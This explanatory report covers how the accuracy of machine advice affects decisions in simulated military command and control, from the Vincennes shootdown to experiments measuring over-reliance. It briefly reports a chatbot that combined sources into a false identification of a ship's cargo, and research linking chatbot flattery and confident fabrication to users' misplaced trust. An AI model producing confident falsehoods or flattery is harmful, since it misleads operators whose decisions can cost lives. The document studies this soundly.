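# How the accuracy of AI advice affects military decisions in simulated command and control

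## The two errors people can make with machine advice

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to identify aircraft, pick targets and compare plans. Researchers study how people use them in simulated command and control, meaning laboratory tasks, scenarios and exercises that reproduce part of the work of directing forces. A participant might play an air-defence officer and receive a machine's recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers record whether the participant's decisions are correct, how long they take and how confident the participant feels.

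Much of this work concerns two errors. Over-reliance is following machine advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting machine advice that is right. Something close to each error has occurred in real operations, though neither case is as clear-cut as an experiment would be.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, carrying some 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and showed operators their course, speed and altitude. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared that belief with the ship's data tapes, which showed that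 the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

The mistake began soon after Flight 655 took off, when an operator picked up a military identification code and announced a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left his equipment trained on the airfield, which civilian and military aircraft shared, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached that code to Flight 655, but a crew member labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large display, and from then on the human mistake looked like information from the system.

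Shortly before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his console showed it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the warning on without checking his own console, which would also have shown a climb. The adviser later testified that data meant nothing to him, because he had reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable.

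Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had taken his tactical information from the system alone. The case only loosely resembles under-reliance, however. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The crew therefore had no recommendation to reject, only correct data that they did not use. The large display in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings.

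Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, puts some of the blame on the Aegis computer. Cox writes that the airliner had acquired a new track number and that the computer had reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he therefore got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 investigation ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships. But its timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the launch and got an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, which seems to fit Cox's account. If Cox is right, the crew relied on the system and its confusing design misled them, although anyone who looked up the new number could still have seen that the airliner was climbing.

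The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate with a less advanced radar, saw that the contact was climbing and giving off no fighter's radar signals, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this assessment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information.

### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

The second case came to light in September 2026. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

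Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* summarises CNN's account of how the error arose. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

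It is unclear who those officials were. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", whom other press accounts do not mention. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that CNN's report does not establish how the error came to light. The whole story rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

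This is a much better example of over-reliance than the Vincennes is of under-reliance, because a machine gave a definite wrong answer and people acted on it. Keating calls it a textbook example of excessive trust in automation, which may be premature because nobody outside the command knows what checks the analyst made. Unlike the analyst, the officers who prepared the boarding had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, and officials seem to have learned only late that a chatbot had helped to write it. If the officers made a mistake, it was trusting a familiar kind of document. An experiment that tells participants "this recommendation comes from an AI" therefore reproduces the analyst's situation but probably not the officers'.

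### What decision-support systems do in a headquarters

Headquarters staff identify radar contacts and buildings, decide which targets matter, assign units or weapons to them, and compare courses of action, which are proposed plans for using forces to reach an objective. Software can help at each step. In 1988, the Aegis system tracked and displayed contacts. Newer systems also make recommendations.

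The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, is the most prominent current example. Keating describes it as an AI command-and-control system that enabled US forces to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One of those strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, probably because the system held outdated data. Investigators also found that an analyst's note had gone unread and that separate systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Maven's exact part in the strike is still in question. Palantir has since changed the software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Advice can be wrong because its inputs are outdated, even when the algorithm works correctly, and a user who sees only the recommendation is unlikely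 to notice.

General-purpose chatbots have spread even more widely. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months. It is unknown whether the analyst in the ship case used it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do. It argues that forces lack both accurate models and direct data for the second kind. If so, a system should predict a missile's path better than an enemy commander's response to a plan. CSET also warns that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can produce false information in a confident tone, generate made-up justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

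### Four outcomes, and the tendencies behind them

Advice accuracy is the share of a system's recommendations that are correct; older papers call it reliability. Each recommendation is right or wrong, and the person follows or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The two cases above are rough examples of three of them. For the fourth, rejecting wrong advice, Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system falsely reported an American missile launch.

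| Machine's output | Person's response | Result | A real case close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Correct decision | The captain of USS Sides reads a climbing track and judges it an airliner |
| Right | Rejects or ignores it | Under-reliance | The Vincennes crew report a descent while their consoles show a climb |
| Wrong | Follows it | Over-reliance | An analyst reports a chatbot's false identification of a ship's cargo |
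| Wrong | Rejects it | Error avoided | Petrov treats a missile warning as false |

The share of correct decisions does not show whether an officer relies on machine advice too much or too little. Suppose a system labels 100 contacts as hostile or civilian and gets 80 right. One officer follows every label, so he makes 80 correct decisions and his 20 mistakes are all over-reliance. Another officer rejects all 20 wrong labels but also rejects 20 of the right ones. She makes 80 correct decisions too, but her 20 mistakes are all under-reliance. The two officers need opposite training, and in air defence their mistakes can have different consequences, since accepting a false "hostile" label can kill the passengers of an airliner and rejecting a true one can lose the ship.

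The example has only two labels, so a person who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. With several options, a person can reject bad advice and still choose badly, as when a staff rejects a poor plan and adopts a worse one.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what a person did. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, is one reason people over-rely. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst passes on a chatbot's false identification without checking it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an operator overlooks an approaching aircraft because no alarm sounded. People can also over-rely without automation bias if they check carefully and find that the available evidence agrees with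 the machine, but are still wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, and it leads to under-reliance. The Vincennes adviser's remark about trusting people resembles algorithm aversion, but he gave no sign of distrusting Aegis; he just did not look at it. He also accepted a colleague's word without checking it, so unchecked acceptance is not limited to machine advice. To show that people respond differently because advice comes from a machine, a researcher has to give some participants the same advice under a human's name.

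Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or follows a system and how accurate it is. Following advice at the same rate as the system is accurate doesn't ensure good decisions. An officer who followed a random 80 of the 100 labels would, on average, follow 64 right labels and reject 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions. Following every label would give 80. To do better than the system, a person needs some way of telling which recommendations are wrong. Transparency, which is how much of its reasoning, data or uncertainty a system shows with its advice, may help.

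High accuracy doesn't make checking unnecessary either, because a reviewer who approves every recommendation also approves the wrong ones. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

### Measuring speed, accuracy and confidence separately

Speed is one of the main arguments for military AI, but a fast decision can still be wrong. According to Outlook India, one of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

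The measured length of a decision depends on when timing starts. In the Vincennes case, the decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the first radar detection, and about three minutes and 40 seconds after the captain learned of a possible threat. Crist put the captain's real decision window, once the aircraft was nearing ten miles, at less than one minute. In an experiment, decision time runs from the presentation of a problem or recommendation to the decision, and a result means little unless the researchers state when they started and stopped timing.

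Confidence is a person's rating of how sure they are of their own decision. The petty officer who reported the descent was certain he was watching an F-14, and he was wrong, so confidence is poor evidence of accuracy. Confidence also differs from trust in the system. The captain of USS Sides judged correctly but still trusted another ship's radar more than his own reading. An officer might also distrust a planning tool in general but feel sure of one of its plans because she has checked it by hand. A questionnaire that asks only "do you trust the system?" measures neither confidence nor accuracy.

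Recent work on chatbots gives some reason to think that the three measures can diverge. Defense One (2026) reported Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. It also described a Princeton paper that linked chatbots' flattery to a false sense of confidence. As Defense One describes them, both findings concern chatbot users in general, so it is unclear how far they apply to trained officers.

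### Why researchers use simulation

Real incidents are hard to judge. In the ship case, the true cargo is still not public. Fogarty had second-by-second recordings, far more than most investigators get, but Crowe still concluded that the investigation had not satisfactorily explained why the crew saw a descent. Nobody can rerun the incident with an accurate altitude report to see whether the captain would still have fired.

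Incidents are also a skewed sample, because the public hears about cases where something went wrong or nearly did, but not about cases where an officer followed good advice and got a good result. A collection of incidents therefore cannot show how often people over-rely or under-rely on a system.

In a simulation, nobody dies if a participant decides wrongly, and the experimenter knows the ground truth, the correct answer, and can score both the advice and the decision against it. Many experimenters use scripted advice, which they write beforehand and present as a machine's output. This lets them choose how many errors to include, show every participant the same errors, and change the accuracy of the advice while holding everything else fixed.

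That last advantage is also a weakness, because the participants know it too. And because researchers need a correct answer, they tend to study tasks such as identifying a contact rather than questions such as what the enemy will do next, which CSET thinks will always be uncertain.

The Vincennes investigation included proposals for similar research. Crist suggested that the Navy build measures of human effectiveness into its battle simulations to test how overload and stress affect the people in them. Fogarty wanted live missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones would fly like airliners, close to simulated hostile targets.

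## How experiments vary the accuracy of advice and score the decisions

An experimenter who scripts a machine's advice has to decide how often the advice will be wrong. If it is very rarely wrong, the experimenter can observe hardly any over-reliance, but if it is wrong too often, participants stop trusting the system. The experiment then measures how people treat a tool they already distrust.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma-care staff decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The task isn't military, but like an air-defence crew, the participants had to make life-and-death decisions under time pressure as information arrived gradually.

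Each participant worked through 12 simulated cases based on past patients. Three came without support, three with a display that summarised the patient's data, and six with a similar display plus recommendations. Each of those six cases had two recommendations, one on transfusion and one on surgery, and nine of the 12 recommendations were right. The researchers chose 75% accuracy because it gave them enough errors to study over-reliance without, they hoped, destroying trust in the system. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled estimate that an aid may be worse than none if its accuracy is below 70–75%, which is close to the level used here. Because the experiment tested only one accuracy level, it could show whether recommendations of this quality help, but not how doctors would treat better or worse ones.

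The 75% figure also depends on what the researchers counted as correct. For transfusions, two physicians independently reviewed each patient's chart, and the researchers dropped four candidate cases on which the physicians disagreed. For brain surgery, the researchers counted whatever the hospital had done as correct, though it may not always have been what the patient needed.

Two aids with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested two versions of a mine-detection aid, each right on 83 of every 100 trials. One version raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, while the other raised 12 false alarms and missed 5. The value of a given accuracy also depends on the number of options. Advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing when there are two options, but much better than guessing when there are six.

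### Scripted advice or a working system

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Fifteen used real AI models and seven simulated them. Simulating the AI lets researchers control its errors. A real model makes the kinds of errors that real users would encounter, but researchers can't choose when they happen and may have to run many cases to collect enough of them.

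Which cases the AI gets wrong probably matters as much as how often it is wrong. If a real system tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, its users are unlikely to catch the mistakes. An experiment that assigns errors at random would then underestimate over-reliance, because some errors would be on easy cases, where people notice them. Mastrianni and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving wrong recommendations only on decisions that were borderline according to a statistical model of real patients.

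A scripted error can also be too easy to spot. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a mission-planning experiment with 80% accurate advice, participants could inspect the aid's reasoning. If visible mistakes had appeared only when the recommendation was wrong, participants could have picked the alternative plan whenever they noticed one. The researchers therefore added harmless mistakes to 10% of the trials on which the recommendation was right.

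Researchers do not always mean the same thing by accuracy. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a similar experiment, counted a trial as unreliable if the aid gave inaccurate information, even when it recommended the right plan. Its reliability levels of 65% and 90% are therefore not quite shares of correct recommendations.

### Steady accuracy, single errors and sudden changes

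Experiments most often fix the accuracy of advice for a long block of trials. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave 100 adults a simulated command-and-control task with a map of enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the friendly unit that should engage it. They did 50 trials unaided, then 50 with recommendations that were always right, then 200 with recommendations that were right 80% of the time. Each person saw 40 wrong recommendations, enough for a usable estimate of how that person handles bad advice.

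A long block shows how people behave once they have had time to get used to a system. It provides little data on the first failure, because after one wrong recommendation participants know that the system can fail. Researchers can study the first failure by planting a single error after a long run of good advice, but then each participant supplies only one observation. Researchers who study driving automation have the same difficulty. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* notes that reliable estimates need several repetitions of the same failure, but participants who repeatedly face the same few failures become practised at handling them.

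Zhang and colleagues compared presenting aids of different accuracy in separate sessions with mixing them at random. Their participants judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with help from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. In the first experiment, each aid had its own session, and people did clearly better when the 82% aid was right than when it was wrong. The 50% aid produced no such difference, which suggests that participants had learned to give it little weight. In the second experiment, the aids appeared in random order. Performance then depended on whether the particular suggestion was right, with little further effect of which aid gave it. The researchers suspect that mixing the aids made it hard to form an expectation about either. An officer who switches between several tools may be closer to this second situation. If so, experiments with one aid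 per session would overstate how well she knows each tool.

Accuracy can also change without warning. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students sorted ships into six types with an automated adviser. In one condition, the adviser's accuracy started at 90%, dropped to 30%, and then recovered. After every ship, the students estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be right. Their estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind it, and depended heavily on the most recent outcomes.

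One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues tested, the delta rule, gives a simple account of why recent outcomes weigh so much:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α, between 0 and 1, is how fast the person learns. If α is 0.2 and the person thinks the adviser is 80% accurate, one error lowers that estimate to 64%, and a correct recommendation after that raises it only to about 71%. In this model, two participants who see the same number of errors in a different order can end a block with quite different estimates of the adviser's accuracy.

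### Comparing people with themselves or with others

Zhang and colleagues tested every participant at every level of accuracy. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in skill between people distort the results less, and researchers need fewer participants. However, experience with one version of a system can affect how a person judges the next. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) therefore showed each person only one version.

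Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, provide evidence that the order in which people experience different levels of accuracy affects their trust in an assistant. Eighty online participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue, with help from an assistant whose accuracy either rose through six levels from 50% to 100% or fell through the same levels. The group that began with perfect advice reported more trust throughout.

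A common remedy is to vary the order across participants, as Zhang and colleagues did with their sessions. Parasuraman and colleagues used the same order for everybody, which makes their results harder to interpret. By the time participants received the 80% accurate advice, they had practised the task and had just received 50 perfect recommendations in a row. The practice might have made them better at catching errors, and the perfect advice might have made them less inclined to look for them.

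Assigning each condition to a separate group avoids carry-over effects but requires more people, and the groups should face equally difficult cases. *Transparent Automated Advice* kept 90 trials, three-quarters of the total, identical in the 65% and 90% conditions.

### What participants know about the system

Mastrianni and colleagues told participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes but didn't give an error rate, to avoid biasing them. This suits a study of how people treat an unfamiliar system, but it can't show whether they would do better if they knew how accurate the system was.

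In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants judged whether faces were computer-generated, with help from an AI that was 60% or 90% accurate. The researchers gave figures for the AI's accuracy, some of them false. Participants agreed more often with the more accurate AI even when told it was only 60% accurate, so they were partly judging it by its performance. Knowing the true figure helped, but participants who knew the AI was 90% accurate still got only 65% of their answers right, when they could have got 90% by copying it.

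Telling people how accurate an aid is can also change their own estimates of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which everyone used an aid that was 75% accurate, but different groups were told it was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The groups told 60% or 75% underestimated its accuracy, and the group told 90% gave the most accurate estimates, even though that figure was false.

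Participants can also learn how good a system is from feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, as did Holland and Neyedli, and the ship-classification experiments showed participants the correct answer each time. Officers in the field seldom get such feedback, so experiments without it are probably closer to much military work. Experiments with constant feedback show what people can learn under good conditions.

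Even with feedback, people may learn less than one would expect. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, trust ratings hardly changed with the assistant's accuracy. In the first of the two experiments in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), learning the outcomes clearly improved people's predictions, but the improvement in the second was smaller and could have been due to chance.

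### Advice before or after a first judgement

If the advice is on the screen from the start, a researcher can't tell a participant who followed it from one who would have given the same answer anyway. Most researchers therefore ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them revise it. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

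When the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer is no evidence of reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. When they differ, researchers can calculate two rates:

- Among cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, how often did the person switch?
- Among cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, how often did the person stay put?

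Under this scoring, over-reliance means giving up a right answer for a wrong one after seeing the advice. This leaves out people who were already wrong and whose answer matched the advice. Such agreement may still do harm, for example if it stops someone from checking again.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice also changes the behaviour under study. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, earlier research found that people who commit to an answer first can become less willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. They also describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when the advice came first. Officers who see a recommendation immediately may never form an independent judgement, so results from the two-step procedure may not apply to them.

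The trauma-care experiment shows how much the measured rate of over-reliance depends on the scoring. Participants could answer at any time, and the recommendations appeared only after a recorded account of the case had finished. Participants saw 71 wrong recommendations and gave a wrong final answer in 34 of those cases. Scoring only the final answers would put over-reliance at 48%. But in 26 of the 34 cases, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared and kept it. The recommendation could therefore have led the participant to a wrong answer in at most 8 of the 71 cases, or 11%.

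The same timing data make the experiment's main result harder to interpret. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the display and recommendations as with no support. But among final answers that participants chose while the recording was still playing, 64% were correct in the recommendation condition and 56% in the unsupported one. The recommendations can hardly have caused that gap, because they had not appeared yet. The display does not seem to explain it either, because only 55% of these early answers were correct when participants had the display without recommendations. Chance or differences between cases may explain part of the overall improvement.

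### From following rates to correct decisions

In a task with two options, such as labelling a contact hostile or civilian, three numbers determine how often the final decision is correct:

final accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)(1 − b)

Here r is the accuracy of the advice, a is the rate at which the person follows right advice, and b is the rate at which the person follows wrong advice. The first term counts right advice that the person follows. The second counts wrong advice that the person rejects, because rejecting the wrong option in a two-option task means choosing the right one.

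In a hypothetical example, people follow almost all the advice from an adviser that is 95% accurate and are much warier of one that is 60% accurate.

| | 95% accurate adviser | 60% accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (a) | 98% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed (b) | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong recommendations per 100 decisions | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions from following wrong advice, per 100 | 4 | 12 |
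| Wrong decisions from rejecting right advice, per 100 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Final accuracy | 94.1% | 76% |

The formula gives 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941 for the first adviser and 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.76 for the second.

People follow 80% of the better adviser's wrong recommendations and 30% of the worse adviser's, but this leads to only 4 wrong decisions per 100 with the better adviser, against 12 with the worse one. Readers need both rates, because the rate per wrong recommendation alone could make the better adviser look more dangerous, and the rate per decision alone could hide the fact that its users miss four errors out of five. The rate per wrong recommendation measures how well people catch errors, and will matter most if the system suddenly gets worse, for instance because an enemy has learned to deceive it. The rate per decision measures how much damage over-reliance does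 while the system's accuracy holds.

Neither rate shows whether people are better off with the advice, because some of those wrong decisions would have happened anyway. Let u be the accuracy of people working alone, and assume it is the same for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong. The change that the advice brings is then:

r(a − u) − (1 − r)(b − (1 − u))

The first part is the gain from right advice and the second is the loss from wrong advice. If people are right 70% of the time without help, they would have got 30% of the second adviser's 40 cases with wrong advice wrong on their own. That is 12 errors, the same number as in the table, so the wrong advice did no net harm, and the adviser raises overall accuracy by six points. If people are right 85% of the time without help, the same adviser lowers their accuracy by nine points. The first adviser raises accuracy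 at both baselines.

The decisions can also be compared with the machine's own accuracy. Anyone who always followed the 95% accurate adviser would score 95%, slightly more than the 94.1% in the table, so the human reviewers in this example make the decisions a little worse. With the 60% accurate adviser, they score 16 points higher than the adviser alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't measure over- and under-reliance and only test whether people with AI beat people alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard, the score of the person alone or the machine alone, whichever is better.

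Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons people fall short of the best achievable result. A person may side with the machine too often or too rarely, or may do so about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. A warning to "trust the system less" addresses only over-reliance and doesn't help an officer tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The data from Parasuraman and colleagues show what the unaided comparison adds. They compared two groups of 50 people with different variants of a gene that affects dopamine, a finding they said needed replication. One group was 90.6% accurate when the advice was right and 75.4% accurate when it was wrong. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 87.6%, the overall accuracy that the researchers reported. (The task had more than two options, so one has to use the measured 75.4% in place of 1 − b.)

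The researchers called the 15-point fall from 90.6% to 75.4% automation bias. But this group scored 82.5% unaided, so wrong advice lowered its score by only about 7 points compared with no advice. The other group scored higher with wrong advice (86.5%) than unaided (83.9%), probably because the unaided trials always came first and the group had improved with practice.

The formula also helps explain Holland and Neyedli's finding that performance rose and fell with the assistant's accuracy although trust did not. If a and b stay fixed, final accuracy changes with r at a rate of a + b − 1, which is zero for people who ignore the advice and larger the more they follow it. Performance can therefore change with the assistant's accuracy even if nobody changes how they use the advice. The link between performance and the assistant's accuracy was stronger in the group that began with perfect advice,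 which fits Holland and Neyedli's suggestion that this group relied on the assistant more.

### Recording decision time

Parasuraman and colleagues ended each trial when the participant clicked a response or after ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues allowed two seconds for a response and discarded those faster than 0.1 seconds or slower than 1.5 seconds. They compared average times for correct answers only, which can't show whether people accept wrong advice quickly.

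In the trauma-care experiment, the clock started when the participant played the recording, which lasted 73 to 108 seconds, and stopped 30 seconds after the recording ended. Because the cases differed in length, the researchers expressed each answer time as a share of the time allowed, and they found no difference between the three conditions. But participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination, and the recommendations came after those results. The comparison of first-answer times is therefore weak evidence of whether recommendations speed people up or slow them down.

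Time limits make an experiment more like combat, but they also cut off the slowest decisions. Suppose a participant notices that a recommendation looks wrong and would need 14 seconds to check it. Under a 10-second limit, the researcher records a hurried answer or none. The need to check then lowers accuracy instead of lengthening the recorded decision time, so the average decision time understates how long checking takes.

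The effect of time pressure on reliance may depend on when the advice arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments in which people with less time stuck more closely to whichever answer came first. In one, participants saw the machine's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, participants gave their own answer first, and those with more time were more willing to drop it for the machine's.

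### Comparing confidence with correctness

Participants in the ship-classification experiments rated their confidence in each answer before they saw the advice, so the ratings reflect their own judgement. Ratings taken after the advice would also reflect their opinion of the machine. Researchers need both to tell whether advice changes confidence. Holland and Neyedli asked participants every ten trials whether they were confident in their ability to do the task. The answers measure general self-confidence and can't be matched to particular decisions. Mastrianni, Zhang and Parasuraman and their colleagues measured accuracy and time but did not report participants' confidence in their decisions.

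*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the simplest comparison with correctness. It asked participants how many answers they thought they had got right and subtracted the actual number. Someone who got 7 right scores +2 if they estimated 9, which is overconfidence, and −2 if they estimated 5. The study also recorded the absolute difference, which is 2 in both cases.

A participant who correctly estimates that they got 9 of 12 decisions right may still have been most confident about the three they got wrong. To detect this, researchers have to collect a confidence rating for every decision. They can then check whether participants are more confident when they are right, and whether, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. For an officer deciding which recommendations to double-check, accurate confidence in each decision is more useful than an accurate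 estimate of the total.

### When errors are rare

Researchers can measure over-reliance only on trials where the advice is wrong, and experiments often include few of them. The trauma-care experiment had three. Someone who follows 30% of wrong recommendations would follow none of the three about a third of the time, so three trials cannot reliably distinguish that person from someone who never follows wrong advice. With forty such trials, researchers could estimate the person's rate to within about 14 percentage points either way.

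Pooling data across participants makes estimates more precise, but not always precise enough to be conclusive. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid recommended manoeuvres and gave bad advice on eight trials. Participants who could see more of its reasoning followed 60.6% of the bad recommendations, and the others followed 51.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that transparency made no difference. Judging by the standard errors, the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 8 percentage points to an increase of about 26 in how often participants followed bad advice.

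The more accurate an aid is, the more trials a researcher needs to collect a given number of errors, so the systems that armed forces would most like to field are the hardest to study this way. Collecting 40 errors per person takes 200 trials with an 80% accurate aid and 800 with a 95% accurate one.

When so few trials are informative, excluding participants can also affect the result. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 people in their first experiment for getting fewer than half of the difficult trials right when the 82% accurate aid was wrong. They took these scores as a sign of inattention. They may have been right, but strong over-reliance on the aid would produce the same scores, and removing over-reliant people makes the remaining group look more careful than the original one.

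## Laboratory targeting tasks with advice of fixed accuracy

In the simplest military experiments, participants look at a map of units, pick a target and choose who should attack it, while an aid gives them advice of known accuracy. The rules of the task determine the right answer, so participants don't have to guess what an enemy is planning. These tasks leave out much of real command, but they let researchers measure how much wrong advice worsens decisions.

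### Showing information or recommending an action

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) divides a decision into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It calls support for the first two stages information automation and support for the last two decision automation. The American THAAD missile-defence system, for example, automates the first three stages to a fairly high degree but leaves a human in control of the last.

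Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, tested whether a faulty aid does more damage when it recommends an action than when it only supplies information. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The aid came in four versions:

- an unranked list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with information such as the distances between them
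- a list of all possible pairings in order of priority
- the three best pairings
- the single best pairing

The unranked list is information automation, while the other versions are decision automation because they tell the user which pairings are better. The aid was right 80% of the time at one accuracy level and 60% at the other. The researchers measured how accurate the users' decisions were and how long they took.

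Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the aid made decisions more accurate when it was right. The gain was smallest with the unranked list and largest with the single best pairing. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the unranked list.

Crocoll and Coury found much the same in 1990 with a simulated air-defence task. Participants had to identify and engage targets, and imperfect support did more harm when it recommended an identification than when it only reported the target's status.

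Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two explanations. People who get an unranked list still have to weigh the options themselves, with the raw data in front of them. People who get a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. The second explanation can't fully explain the result, because accuracy still fell when the ranking was wrong, even though the ranked list contained every possible pairing. Putting a bad option at the top was apparently enough to mislead people.

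They conclude that decision automation in high-risk settings should stay at a moderate level unless designers can guarantee perfect reliability. The experiment only partly supports this. Offering three options instead of one reduced the benefit of correct advice, but accuracy still dropped sharply when the advice was wrong. Only the version without any ranking avoided the drop, so the results favour showing information over making recommendations, at least when errors are costly.

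Whether a recommendation is better on average than an unranked list depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a recommendation raises users' accuracy by 10 percentage points over an unranked list when it is right and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong. The two designs break even when the aid is right 75% of the time. With an 80% accurate aid, recommending gains 2 points on average, and with a 60% accurate aid it loses 6. Recommending can therefore be better on average even when a wrong recommendation does more harm than a right one does good. A commander might reasonably accept the risk of a wrong recommendation when choosing which empty building to search first, but not when choosing what to bomb.

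Accuracy dropped more after wrong advice from the 80% accurate aid than from the 60% accurate one. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, because people are more likely to follow errors uncritically when the errors are rarer. The more accurate aid did not necessarily cause more wrong decisions in total, since it gave half as many wrong recommendations.

### The same task with perfect and imperfect advice

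Parasuraman and colleagues used the same kind of task in their experiment on a dopamine-related gene. The map showed three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. Only artillery could attack, and only enemies within 20 kilometres. The artillery unit closest to an enemy had priority, and distance to the headquarters broke ties. Military experts helped set these criteria.

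Three enemies and six artillery units make 18 possible pairings, so a participant who guessed would be right about once in 18 trials. The aid recommended one pairing. Participants, who were 18 to 28 years old, practised for 20 trials and got another 20 if they scored below 70%. The researchers then told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

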